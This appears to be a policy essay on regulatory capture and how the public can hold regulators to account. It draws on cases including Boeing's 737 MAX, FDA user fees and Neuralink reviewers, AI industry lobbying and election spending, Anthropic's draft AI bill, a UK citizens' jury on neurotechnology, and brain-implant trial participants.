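A regulator that does what a company wants may simply agree with it. If the FDA approves a good implant, both its maker and patients are pleased. In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss propose a stricter test for capture. Someone alleging it should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy repeatedly moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and that its efforts plausibly helped cause it.

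By this test, a list of meetings, donations or former employees is a reason to look further but proves little. Better evidence would be a draft that officials weakened after a company objected, staff warnings that managers overruled without giving a scientific reason, or a pattern of decisions that changed when a company started paying.

In Carpenter's 2004 model, a regulator cares only about its reputation for catching bad products, but it still favours large, established firms because it has seen more of their work and has less to learn about them. An outsider who saw only the approval times might mistake this for capture.

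### Depending on what the company knows

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is especially prone to capture when it changes fast, has a few rich companies and knows far more than its regulators, and AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, most of whom work for the companies. In 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats the white paper as a case of capture, though any citizen may send officials an argument.

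Businesses seem to persuade officials more often than other groups do. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 American federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other groups had asked for. This may be partly because businesses send more useful evidence, but groups that can't afford to produce such evidence are at a disadvantage either way.

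Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of this dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. According to a House committee's 2020 investigation, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the plane's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 to Boeing.

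The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during testing, and many of the FAA officials responsible didn't know. False sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who responded had perceived undue pressure.

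Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, so some of this was deception rather than capture. But the House investigators also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, which is much closer to what Carpenter and Moss describe. For AI, the most relevant figure is the ratio of 45 to 1,500. Developers would choose the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, and the government would need enough staff to notice when those verifiers were wrong.

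### Jobs on the other side

In 2022 David McMullen became head of the FDA office that reviews neurological devices, including Neuralink's. He left in December 2025 to lead medical affairs at Neuralink, as Bloomberg Law's *Neuralink Hires FDA Brain Chip Regulator to Lead Medical Affairs* (2025) reported. He said his mission was to get safe and effective devices to patients, and that at Neuralink this felt "not just possible, but urgent" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink hires FDA executive*, 2025). Six months earlier its rival Precision Neuroscience (2025) had hired Vivek Pinto, who had overseen four FDA teams that regulated devices in the same field. No public evidence suggests that either man favored his future employer while at the FDA.

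People move from government to AI companies too. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute, and another Biden official, Tarun Chhabra, along with staff who had worked for Republicans, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Others go from industry to government. In 2025 the pharmaceutical executive George Tidmarsh took over the FDA's drug centre, although the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised to close the "revolving door" (Bloomberg Law, *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close*).

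Studies disagree on whether officials who later take industry jobs are more lenient while in office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and found that those who left for firms defending accused companies had generally been tougher in office. The results probably differ because defence firms want lawyers who have won hard cases, while patent applicants want their patents granted. An implant maker could want either an official who approved its device or one who knows why the FDA rejects devices.

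### Who pays the reviewers

Drug companies' fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's prescription drug review in 1993 and 75% in 2023. For medical devices, including implants, the share rose from 11% in 2003 to 44% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA (2026) puts fees at 46.9% of its whole 2025 budget for devices and radiological health.

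In return, industry groups negotiate with the FDA every five years over performance goals, such as how quickly reviewers must finish, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. The health secretary must send Congress the next agreements by 15 January 2027. Both main drug industry groups have backed the new agreement on drugs, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals. At a meeting in April 2026, the FDA gave consumer groups an overview of the proposal, and they raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's (2026) summary.

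*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the first fee law in 1992 to 9.9 months after another law in 2012. It is disputed whether faster reviews have made patients less safe.

A 2008 study by Carpenter and colleagues compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with 216 others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14% of the first group later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the rest. In a longer study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals and safety warnings. Haste may not explain the whole difference, because drugs with unclear data may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. Carpenter said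 that nobody could show, for any single drug, that two more months of review would have saved it.

On the other side, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This comparison depends heavily on how one counts the harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

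All of these studies measure the effects of deadlines, which Congress could have set while paying for the reviewers itself. The studies don't show that a reviewer favours a company because it pays. Since nearly every applicant pays, a reviewer has little reason to prefer one over another, but the agency's leaders have a reason to keep the industry as a whole content.

### Thinking alike

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. One trial had suggested a benefit and a nearly identical one had not. Ten of the 11 advisers said the FDA should not treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in a single year, and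 found that they had jointly written a briefing paper for the advisers.

Officials who have spent a year working on a drug with its maker may start to feel that its failure would be theirs too. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to this closer cooperation. The aducanumab case doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test because patient groups also wanted the drug, so people can disagree about what the public interest required.

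For AI, a shared outlook may matter most in deciding which problems are taken seriously. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction to chatbots and the loss of human skills get too little attention because corporate programmes and technical researchers set much of the AI safety agenda. A developer that earns more when people chat for longer has an obvious reason not to raise the problem of addiction. The risks it does raise, such as biological weapons, may still be real.

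In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published a study based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong goals. The study recorded what the experts believed and did not measure whether industry influence changed any law. It also appeared before AI companies began spending heavily on elections.

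### The Neuralink reviewers

In February 2025 the Trump administration fired more than 1,000 FDA employees. About 20 worked in the office for neurological devices, and several of those reviewed Neuralink's applications, according to Reuters' *FDA staff reviewing Elon Musk's Neuralink were included in employee firings*. Neuralink's owner, Elon Musk, was leading the government's cost-cutting drive and had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. Ross Segan, a senior official whose office oversaw the review team, also lost his job. The campaign group Public Citizen called the situation a "glaring conflict of interest" in *Musk’s DOGE Operatives Should Leave the FDA Alone*.

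Both of Reuters' sources doubted that anyone had singled out the reviewers over Neuralink. According to one of them, the cuts affected probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two on the job and have fewer legal protections. The dismissal letters cited poor performance, but the sources said these employees had received top ratings a few weeks earlier.

About a week later the FDA began asking fired staff to come back. Reuters' *FDA asks fired scientists to return, including some reviewing Musk's Neuralink* (2025) found at least 11 such calls in the device centre, including some to Neuralink's reviewers, but could not confirm that all of those reviewers got an offer. A source told RAPS (2025) that "many or most" of the centre's fired reviewers had received one.

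Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if industry intended it, and there is little sign that it did. The device industry's main trade group criticised the dismissals, because companies can't sell a product until the FDA reviews it and industry fees paid for many of the jobs. Musk may have had a grievance, since the FDA had rejected Neuralink's first request for human trials over safety concerns. Trump had said that Musk would step back from any conflicts of interest, but this relied largely on Musk to recognise them.

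The dismissals may do lasting damage to the reviewers' confidence. Victor Krauthamer, who worked at the FDA for three decades, told Reuters that the dismissals were "intimidating" to those overseeing the trial. A reviewer who has lost a job this way might hesitate to ask the same company another hard question, even if no one has asked for leniency.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the company's pivotal trial in November 2026, for a limited number of people with ALS. The agency also made favourable decisions for the rival firms Paradromics and CorTec that year, so Neuralink was not the only company to benefit. Internal review notes would be much better evidence of capture, especially if they showed that reviewers dropped safety questions in 2025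 that they had pressed before.

### Lobbying and elections

Anthropic began lobbying the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records, according to filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts their total at about $7.5 million instead of $5.8 million because Nvidia counts its lobbying under a different legal definition.

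Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). These sums are ordinary for large technology firms. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Lobbying on AI also extends well beyond AI companies. More than 500 organisations did it in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

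Election spending is much larger. It goes mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns. The AI industry has funded two opposing super PAC networks. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| | Leading the Future | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
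|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of Public First Action's money |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million by Public First Action |
| Spent on 2026 primaries | About $26 million | About $32.1 million |
| Spent on the general election by 20 October | About $8 million | About $6.9 million |
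| Policy | Faster development under one national set of rules | More oversight and a larger role for states |

Both companies emphasise that the groups are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). But Anthropic donated as a company, while Brockman gave as an individual.

The money did not reliably win elections. In the best-known race, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written state AI safety rules and was running for Congress, while an Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary by 35% to 39%. In South Carolina, the Senate candidate Darlene Graham lost in November after two committees had spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Money probably matters more in small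 contests. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a Leading the Future group spent $877,000 supporting his opponent, although with that margin the opponent might have won anyway.

The money could have had an effect even if the candidates it backed lost a few races, because a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

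Nvidia's record is firmer evidence of influence over a regulator. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 the department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

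Some officials sincerely think that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, so the export decision alone isn't enough to establish capture. The Megaspeed case would be stronger evidence if records showed that the lawyers' contact caused the transfer. Possible capture matters for AI safety because the FRONTIER Act would put the same department in charge of suspending dangerous models.

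### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices its own AI bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would examine the largest developers and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger. The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To suspend a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could step in.

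The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

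Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that under the bill, the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped fraudsters. The first objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The bill's approach to enforcement drew sharper criticism. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed to fear enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

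Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information, but weaker on emergency powers and on officials' authority to write rules. He added that those were the powers a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

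Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put a framework the company had published in June into legal language for a few offices, and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him saying that the company would rewrite the section on state laws so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that a developer can shut a model down. Mowshowitz found this an improvement but still unacceptable.

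In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws, and it has long said that Congress should override them only with a very strong national standard. The dispute is over whether its own draft was strong enough. Offering Congress a bill is not capture, and so far Congress has not followed Anthropic's. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to replace only state laws weaker than the federal one, the opposite direction from Anthropic's draft. But legislators without their own technically knowledgeable drafters may find it easiest to start from a company's text.

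### The danger of keeping the experts out

A strict rule against industry ties could leave a regulator with nobody who has built what it regulates. Few companies have trained a frontier model, so a ban on their former employees would exclude nearly everyone who has done it. The remaining staff would have to rely on the developers to explain how the models worked, the same dependence that hurt the FAA.

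Recruitment is already hard. One of the fired FDA scientists asked Reuters how the agency could hire good people when it couldn't offer "Silicon Valley stock or pay" and had taken away their job security.

Some ties also matter more than others. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company under review had about 50% higher odds of voting in its favor, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. A board could therefore more safely accept an engineer who has worked for several AI developers than one who still holds shares in one of them. It could also let former employees run tests but keep them out of decisions about their old company.

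Fear of capture also leads some people to oppose any regulator. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, as when a licence only keeps competitors out. Under weak capture, the rules still do more good than harm, so abolishing them would be a mistake. Without a regulator, companies write their own rules. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would regulate themselves with internal controls and outside audits, a pact that Trump called "morally binding".

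### What reduces capture

**Cooling-off periods.** American law bans former officials for life from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they personally handled. It also bans former senior officials from contacting their old agency on an employer's behalf for a year after they leave. Neither rule stops former officials from taking a job at a company they regulated and advising colleagues there in private.

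Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao examined federal payroll records and found that salaries bunched just below the level at which the one-year ban starts. They estimated that about a third of regulators in the agencies with the strongest links to industry gave up some pay to stay below it. So a ban that depends on salary is easy to avoid. A ban that depends on the work, covering everyone who reviews implants or tests models, would be harder to escape but would put off some recruits unless the regulator paid them during the ban.

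Public funding alone doesn't prevent capture. For example, the FAA charged Boeing no fee for certifying its planes. When taxpayers paid for nearly all of the FDA's reviews, the reviews took more than two years, and companies' impatience helped create industry fees. BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees* reports that Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, proposed lower drug fees. But National Law Review describes 2026 budget proposals that would shrink the taxpayers' share and add a new kind of fee.

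Who sets a regulator's terms probably matters more than who pays for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but it doesn't have to renegotiate its goals with them every five years to get that money. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers a levy while legislators set its deadlines in public. Under another useful safeguard in the FDA's law, the agency can collect fees only while Congress keeps its own contribution above an inflation-adjusted minimum.

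A second reviewer can expose a bad decision by the first. The European Medicines Agency refused the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in December 2021, six months after the FDA approved it. In 2022 Medicare limited payment for it mostly to patients in clinical trials, and few Americans ever took it. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX within about a day, and Europe's soon followed. The FAA waited until 13 March.

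Before the 737 MAX crashes, however, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certificate. A second regulator helps only if it examines the evidence itself, as the second team of auditors did in the Gujarat experiment. The EU's AI Office could provide this check on American models if it runs its own tests rather than only reading the developers' reports.

**Disclosure.** Publishing conflicts of interest is easy, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this, and the estimators didn't correct enough for it. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to act on the conflict once they had admitted it.

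Disclosure works better when somebody can use the information to challenge a decision. Within days of Politico's report, Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of its draft bill. American lobbying reports list the topics and bills a company raised with officials but not the wording it proposed, so the public saw this draft only because someone gave it to a journalist.

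## How could the public hold the body to account?

People outside a regulator need dependable ways to find out what it does and make it change course, because they can't count on leaks like the one that exposed Anthropic's draft bill. Elections and new laws are the most powerful ways to do this, because they can replace the people in charge or take away their powers. But they are slow and deal with only a few questions at a time, while weaker methods can cover many more decisions.

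### Elections and new laws

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the Democrats won. The result will affect what Congress investigates, because the majority party in each chamber picks the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. But Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto bills and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies.

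The vote also did not settle what Congress should do about AI, although many voters had it in mind. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills, one afraid of a catastrophe and one who wants to stay ahead of China could all have told NBC's exit pollsters that AI mattered to them. Each had only one House vote to express their views on AI, prices and everything else.

A majority can lose on an issue when its opponents are more willing to switch candidates over it. Suppose 60% of a district's voters want the government to license frontier models and 40% don't. If a quarter of the supporters and half of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, that is 15% of all voters on one side and 20% on the other, so a candidate gains by opposing licences.

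Legislators can settle a single question, such as whether the country should accept a particular risk, after experts have assessed it. Britain did this with mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg so that a mother doesn't pass on a serious disease. Experts working for Britain's fertility authority first reviewed its safety in 2011, and the authority consulted the public in 2012. The House of Commons voted 382 to 128 in February 2015 to allow it. The authority then judged whether particular clinics were competent, and licensed the first in March 2017.

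That took six years, which might be bearable for brain implants in healthy surgeons but would be far too slow for an AI model that changes every month. Disasters bring faster action. In July 1962, American newspapers reported how narrowly the country had avoided widespread birth defects from the drug thalidomide, and by October Congress had required drug makers to prove that their products worked.

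### Budgets and hearings

A legislative committee can question a regulator's chair within weeks of a decision. Questioning can't reverse the decision, but the chair has to defend it in public, and knowing this may make the staff more careful.

Withholding money is a blunter way to hold a regulator to account. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed banning television advertising aimed at young children. Broadcasters, advertisers and makers of cereals and toys lobbied hard against the ban. Congress let the commission's funding lapse on 1 May 1980, which closed it for a day, and later that month passed a law removing the power it had relied on to propose the ban.

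Elected representatives were overruling unelected officials, as democratic accountability requires. But the result also fits Stigler's account of capture, since the companies had a lot to lose and most parents weren't paying attention. Funding a regulator through a levy on AI developers would protect it from this kind of pressure, but would weaken the public's control as well as the industry's. Legislators could keep some control by approving the size of the levy in public every few years.

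### What courts can correct

Courts can cancel a regulator's decision, usually after a year or more. Judges mostly ask whether the regulator followed the law and explained its decision, and leave the choice of policy to others. In October 1981 the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never explained why it didn't just require airbags. The court sent the question back to the agency rather than ordering airbags itself, and the government issued a new rule in 1984.

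Companies can use the courts more easily than the public can. A developer that is refused a licence can easily show that it has been harmed. American federal courts turn away people who can't show an injury of their own. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of doctors couldn't challenge the FDA's rules on an abortion pill because they neither prescribed nor used the drug. Someone who merely feared harm from an AI model that a regulator had approved could face the same obstacle.

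Judges are also reluctant to make a regulator act, so court review is better at correcting a regulator that is too strict than one that is too lenient. In 1985 the Supreme Court refused to let death row prisoners force the FDA to act on the drugs used in lethal injections, reasoning that agencies must generally be free to choose which violations to pursue. If the secretary of commerce ignored a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act, a lawsuit would probably not help.

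### Published reasons and expiry dates

A duty to publish reasons can work within days, and it makes hearings and lawsuits more useful. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for decades it kept those letters secret. In a study published in 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 of the letters with the companies' public announcements. In 11 cases the company had announced nothing, and the press releases overall mentioned only 14% of the FDA's reasons. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025.

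An AI regulator couldn't publish everything, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous virus might help someone make one. The regulator could publish its decision, the votes and an edited explanation, and give the full explanation to a legislative committee that handles secrets. The public would then rely on a few legislators to check the regulator's reasons, as it already relies on them to check intelligence agencies.

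An expiry date forces legislators to look again at a power they have granted. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the American government was collecting records of nearly everyone's phone calls. Congress argued about the programme for two years. The legal provision behind it expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection.

If a regulator expires unless it is renewed, opponents can end even a good one by blocking its renewal. The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would disappear after seven years if Congress did nothing. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the most intrusive powers, such as emergency suspensions, and let the regulator itself continue.

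### Twenty people in Britain

All these methods work through politicians, judges or officials. The public can also be consulted directly through a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. While preparing guidance for companies that handle neural data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the research foundation Nesta to run one in February 2026.

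Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes how one such jury worked. Twenty people who broadly matched the UK population met online three times over two weeks in March, for eight hours in all, to discuss how to make the most of neurotechnology's benefits while managing its risks. In the first session they learned the basics. In the second they heard about products for wellbeing, work and schools, questioned specialists, and ranked six uses by how comfortable they were with each. In the third they weighed up possible rules.

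Many had thought of neurotechnology as science fiction, but they soon warmed to it, especially for medicine. Most opposed a blanket ban, which they compared to banning the internet. They accepted devices that detect tired drivers, but objected to employers tracking office workers' focus and schools tracking pupils' attention, because the results could count against older or neurodivergent people and because it is hard to say no to a boss or a teacher.

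Some jurors were surprised that British law doesn't automatically give neural data the extra protection it gives health records. Many wanted a new legal category for neural data, because people can't control what their brain signals reveal. They also wanted limits on collecting it from children, and on using it for advertising or for automated decisions about services such as insurance. Near the end, 19 jurors each divided ten points among six safeguards. Most of the points went to the three that need a regulator or a new law, rather than the three that companies could adopt themselves.

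The jurors worried about consent throughout. When they were asked to pick up to three things that would make neurotechnology trustworthy, 13 chose freedom to opt in or out and 12 chose control over their data. They didn't think anyone gives real consent by scrolling past long terms and conditions. They wanted companies to explain each use simply and ask permission first. One juror imagined a device that would show its wearer what it had recorded that day and let them choose what to keep, share or delete.

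The votes are weak evidence of how many Britons agree. Nesta warns against treating the figures as representative, and even if it had drawn the jurors completely at random, a vote of 13 out of 20 would be consistent with anything from about 41% to 85% of the public sharing their view. The jurors also chose among safeguards that the organisers had written. The specialist who introduced wellbeing devices works for Samphire Neuroscience, which sells one, and the jurors later ranked wellbeing among the uses they were most comfortable with. They might have done so anyway, since many already wore smartwatches. The jurors ran out of time to discuss what should happen to companies that break the rules.

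The jurors' reasons are better evidence than their votes. They distinguished monitoring for safety from monitoring for productivity and could explain why, a distinction the California law on workplace sensors doesn't make clearly. But this was one jury that heard one set of speakers, and a second jury might have drawn the line elsewhere. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) goes further than the jury and calls for bans in advance on uses that people can't realistically refuse, including cognitive monitoring at work and profiling of students' attention.

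Nesta's report came out on 22 July. The regulator has promised to use it, but hasn't yet published anything that shows the report's effect. The ICO lists its neurotechnology guidance as being drafted, with a public consultation due to start in December 2026 and a final version in summer 2027. In 2023 it had hoped to finish by 2025.

The ICO can't create the new category itself because its guidance can only explain existing law. Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026) notes that a 2025 act lets a minister add new types to the list of specially protected data, which the law firm thinks could be a quick way to give neural data some extra protection. The jury's main request therefore depends on a minister who didn't commission the jury and has no duty to answer it.

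### When governments listen

In Ireland, a similar exercise helped change the constitution after parliament had agreed to respond to it. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge, and asked it about the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends. In April 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, a more liberal result than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then worked through the recommendations. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban, and a new law followed in December.

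In 2006 the Dutch government asked a similar group, of about 140 citizens, to review the country's voting system. They worked for most of a year and recommended modest changes. By then the party that had wanted the review had left the government, and in 2008 the next government rejected the proposal. The citizens had done much the same work as the Irish group, but no politician in power had a reason to act on it.

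A legal duty to respond can make an assembly's influence depend less on luck. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had to debate what its citizens' assemblies recommend and give reasons for anything it rejects. A regulator of implants could have the same duty, with a deadline. If the ICO had been required to reply within 90 days, it would already have told the jurors which requests it accepted and which it had passed to ministers.

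Companies have organised the largest public deliberations on AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities in all four countries were happy for chatbots to draw on past conversations as long as users knew about it. Meta's sample was far larger than the ICO's, but Meta chose the topic and was free to ignore the answers. Anthropic had the same control over an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for one of its models. Neither group could decide whether the companies should release a model.

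### People who have lived with implants

A jury drawn from the whole population will rarely include anyone with a brain implant, because so few people have one. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident in 2010, had one for seven and a half years. He went to the laboratory two or three days a week, for four hours at a time, and the implant let him move his hand again. According to the French magazine Entrevue, the research team ran short of money and told him that surgeons would have to take the device out and put it back once funding returned. That would have meant two more brain operations. He avoided them, but in 2021 surgeons had to remove the implant permanently because of an infection.

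Burkhart co-founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group for people who have taken part in implant trials. On 10 November 2026 it published *OUR BCI*, a set of recommendations that grew out of a year of online discussions with two Canadian academics. The recommendations cover 13 areas, from finding out about a trial to what happens afterwards. Its contributors want doctors to pass on information about trials even if they wouldn't recommend taking part, and people considering an implant to be able to talk to someone who has had one.

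Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the coalition wants participants to be able to see their own brain data at any time and share it with their doctors. It also wants researchers to pay participants for their time and maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial ends. The Ukrainian news site Minfin adds that the recommendations include a reserve fund for removing implants. They would allow some secrecy agreements, but none that stopped participants from reporting safety problems to a regulator. This matters for accountability because a regulator needs to hear about safety problems to investigate them.

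Only six coalition members took part in this first version, and they plan to revise it every two years. Nobody has to follow it, but the coalition hopes it will lead to a binding code that funders, ethics boards and regulators would enforce.

### Rita Leggett

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had severe epilepsy from the age of three. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, her seizures were so unpredictable that she couldn't go to the supermarket alone. At 49 she joined a trial of an implant made by the American company NeuroVista. It monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time.

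NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and surgeons removed a woman's brain implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes her lasting trauma and suggests that the removal may have infringed her rights. Entrevue writes that the implant was removed against her will. By another account, she agreed to the removal because there would be no company to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected. The two accounts can be reconciled, because she could refuse the operation but nobody could offer her the working device she wanted.

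In interviews for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), a woman in the trial identified only as Patient 6, who appears to be Leggett, said of the device that "it became me". The experience of another participant, Patient 3, was at the opposite extreme.

Today the decision about removing an implant is mostly made before a trial starts, when an ethics committee approves the plan. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* examined how Dutch committees make this decision. One committee wanted researchers to tell participants clearly that surgeons would remove the device at the end of the trial, but also asked for free continued access for those who wanted it. Such promises can be kept only while somebody funds them. An international survey cited by Minfin found that all participants had kept their implants in two-thirds of completed trials, and that the research teams usually took responsibility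 for supporting them.

### Advise, vote or veto?

The coalition only gives advice, which anyone can ignore. A stronger role would be a vote on the regulator's board. By law, the FDA's device panels include a consumer representative and an industry representative, who can speak but not vote.

The case for giving participants a vote is that they know things other members don't. *Participant Engagement, Epistemic Injustice, and Early‐Phase Implanted Neural Device Research* (2025) lists four: what it is like to live with the disability, how the device's new abilities feel, whether those abilities are useful in daily life, and what it is like to be in a trial. Surgeons can learn some of this by asking, but only if they think of the right questions, whereas a participant with a vote on the board can raise it without being asked.

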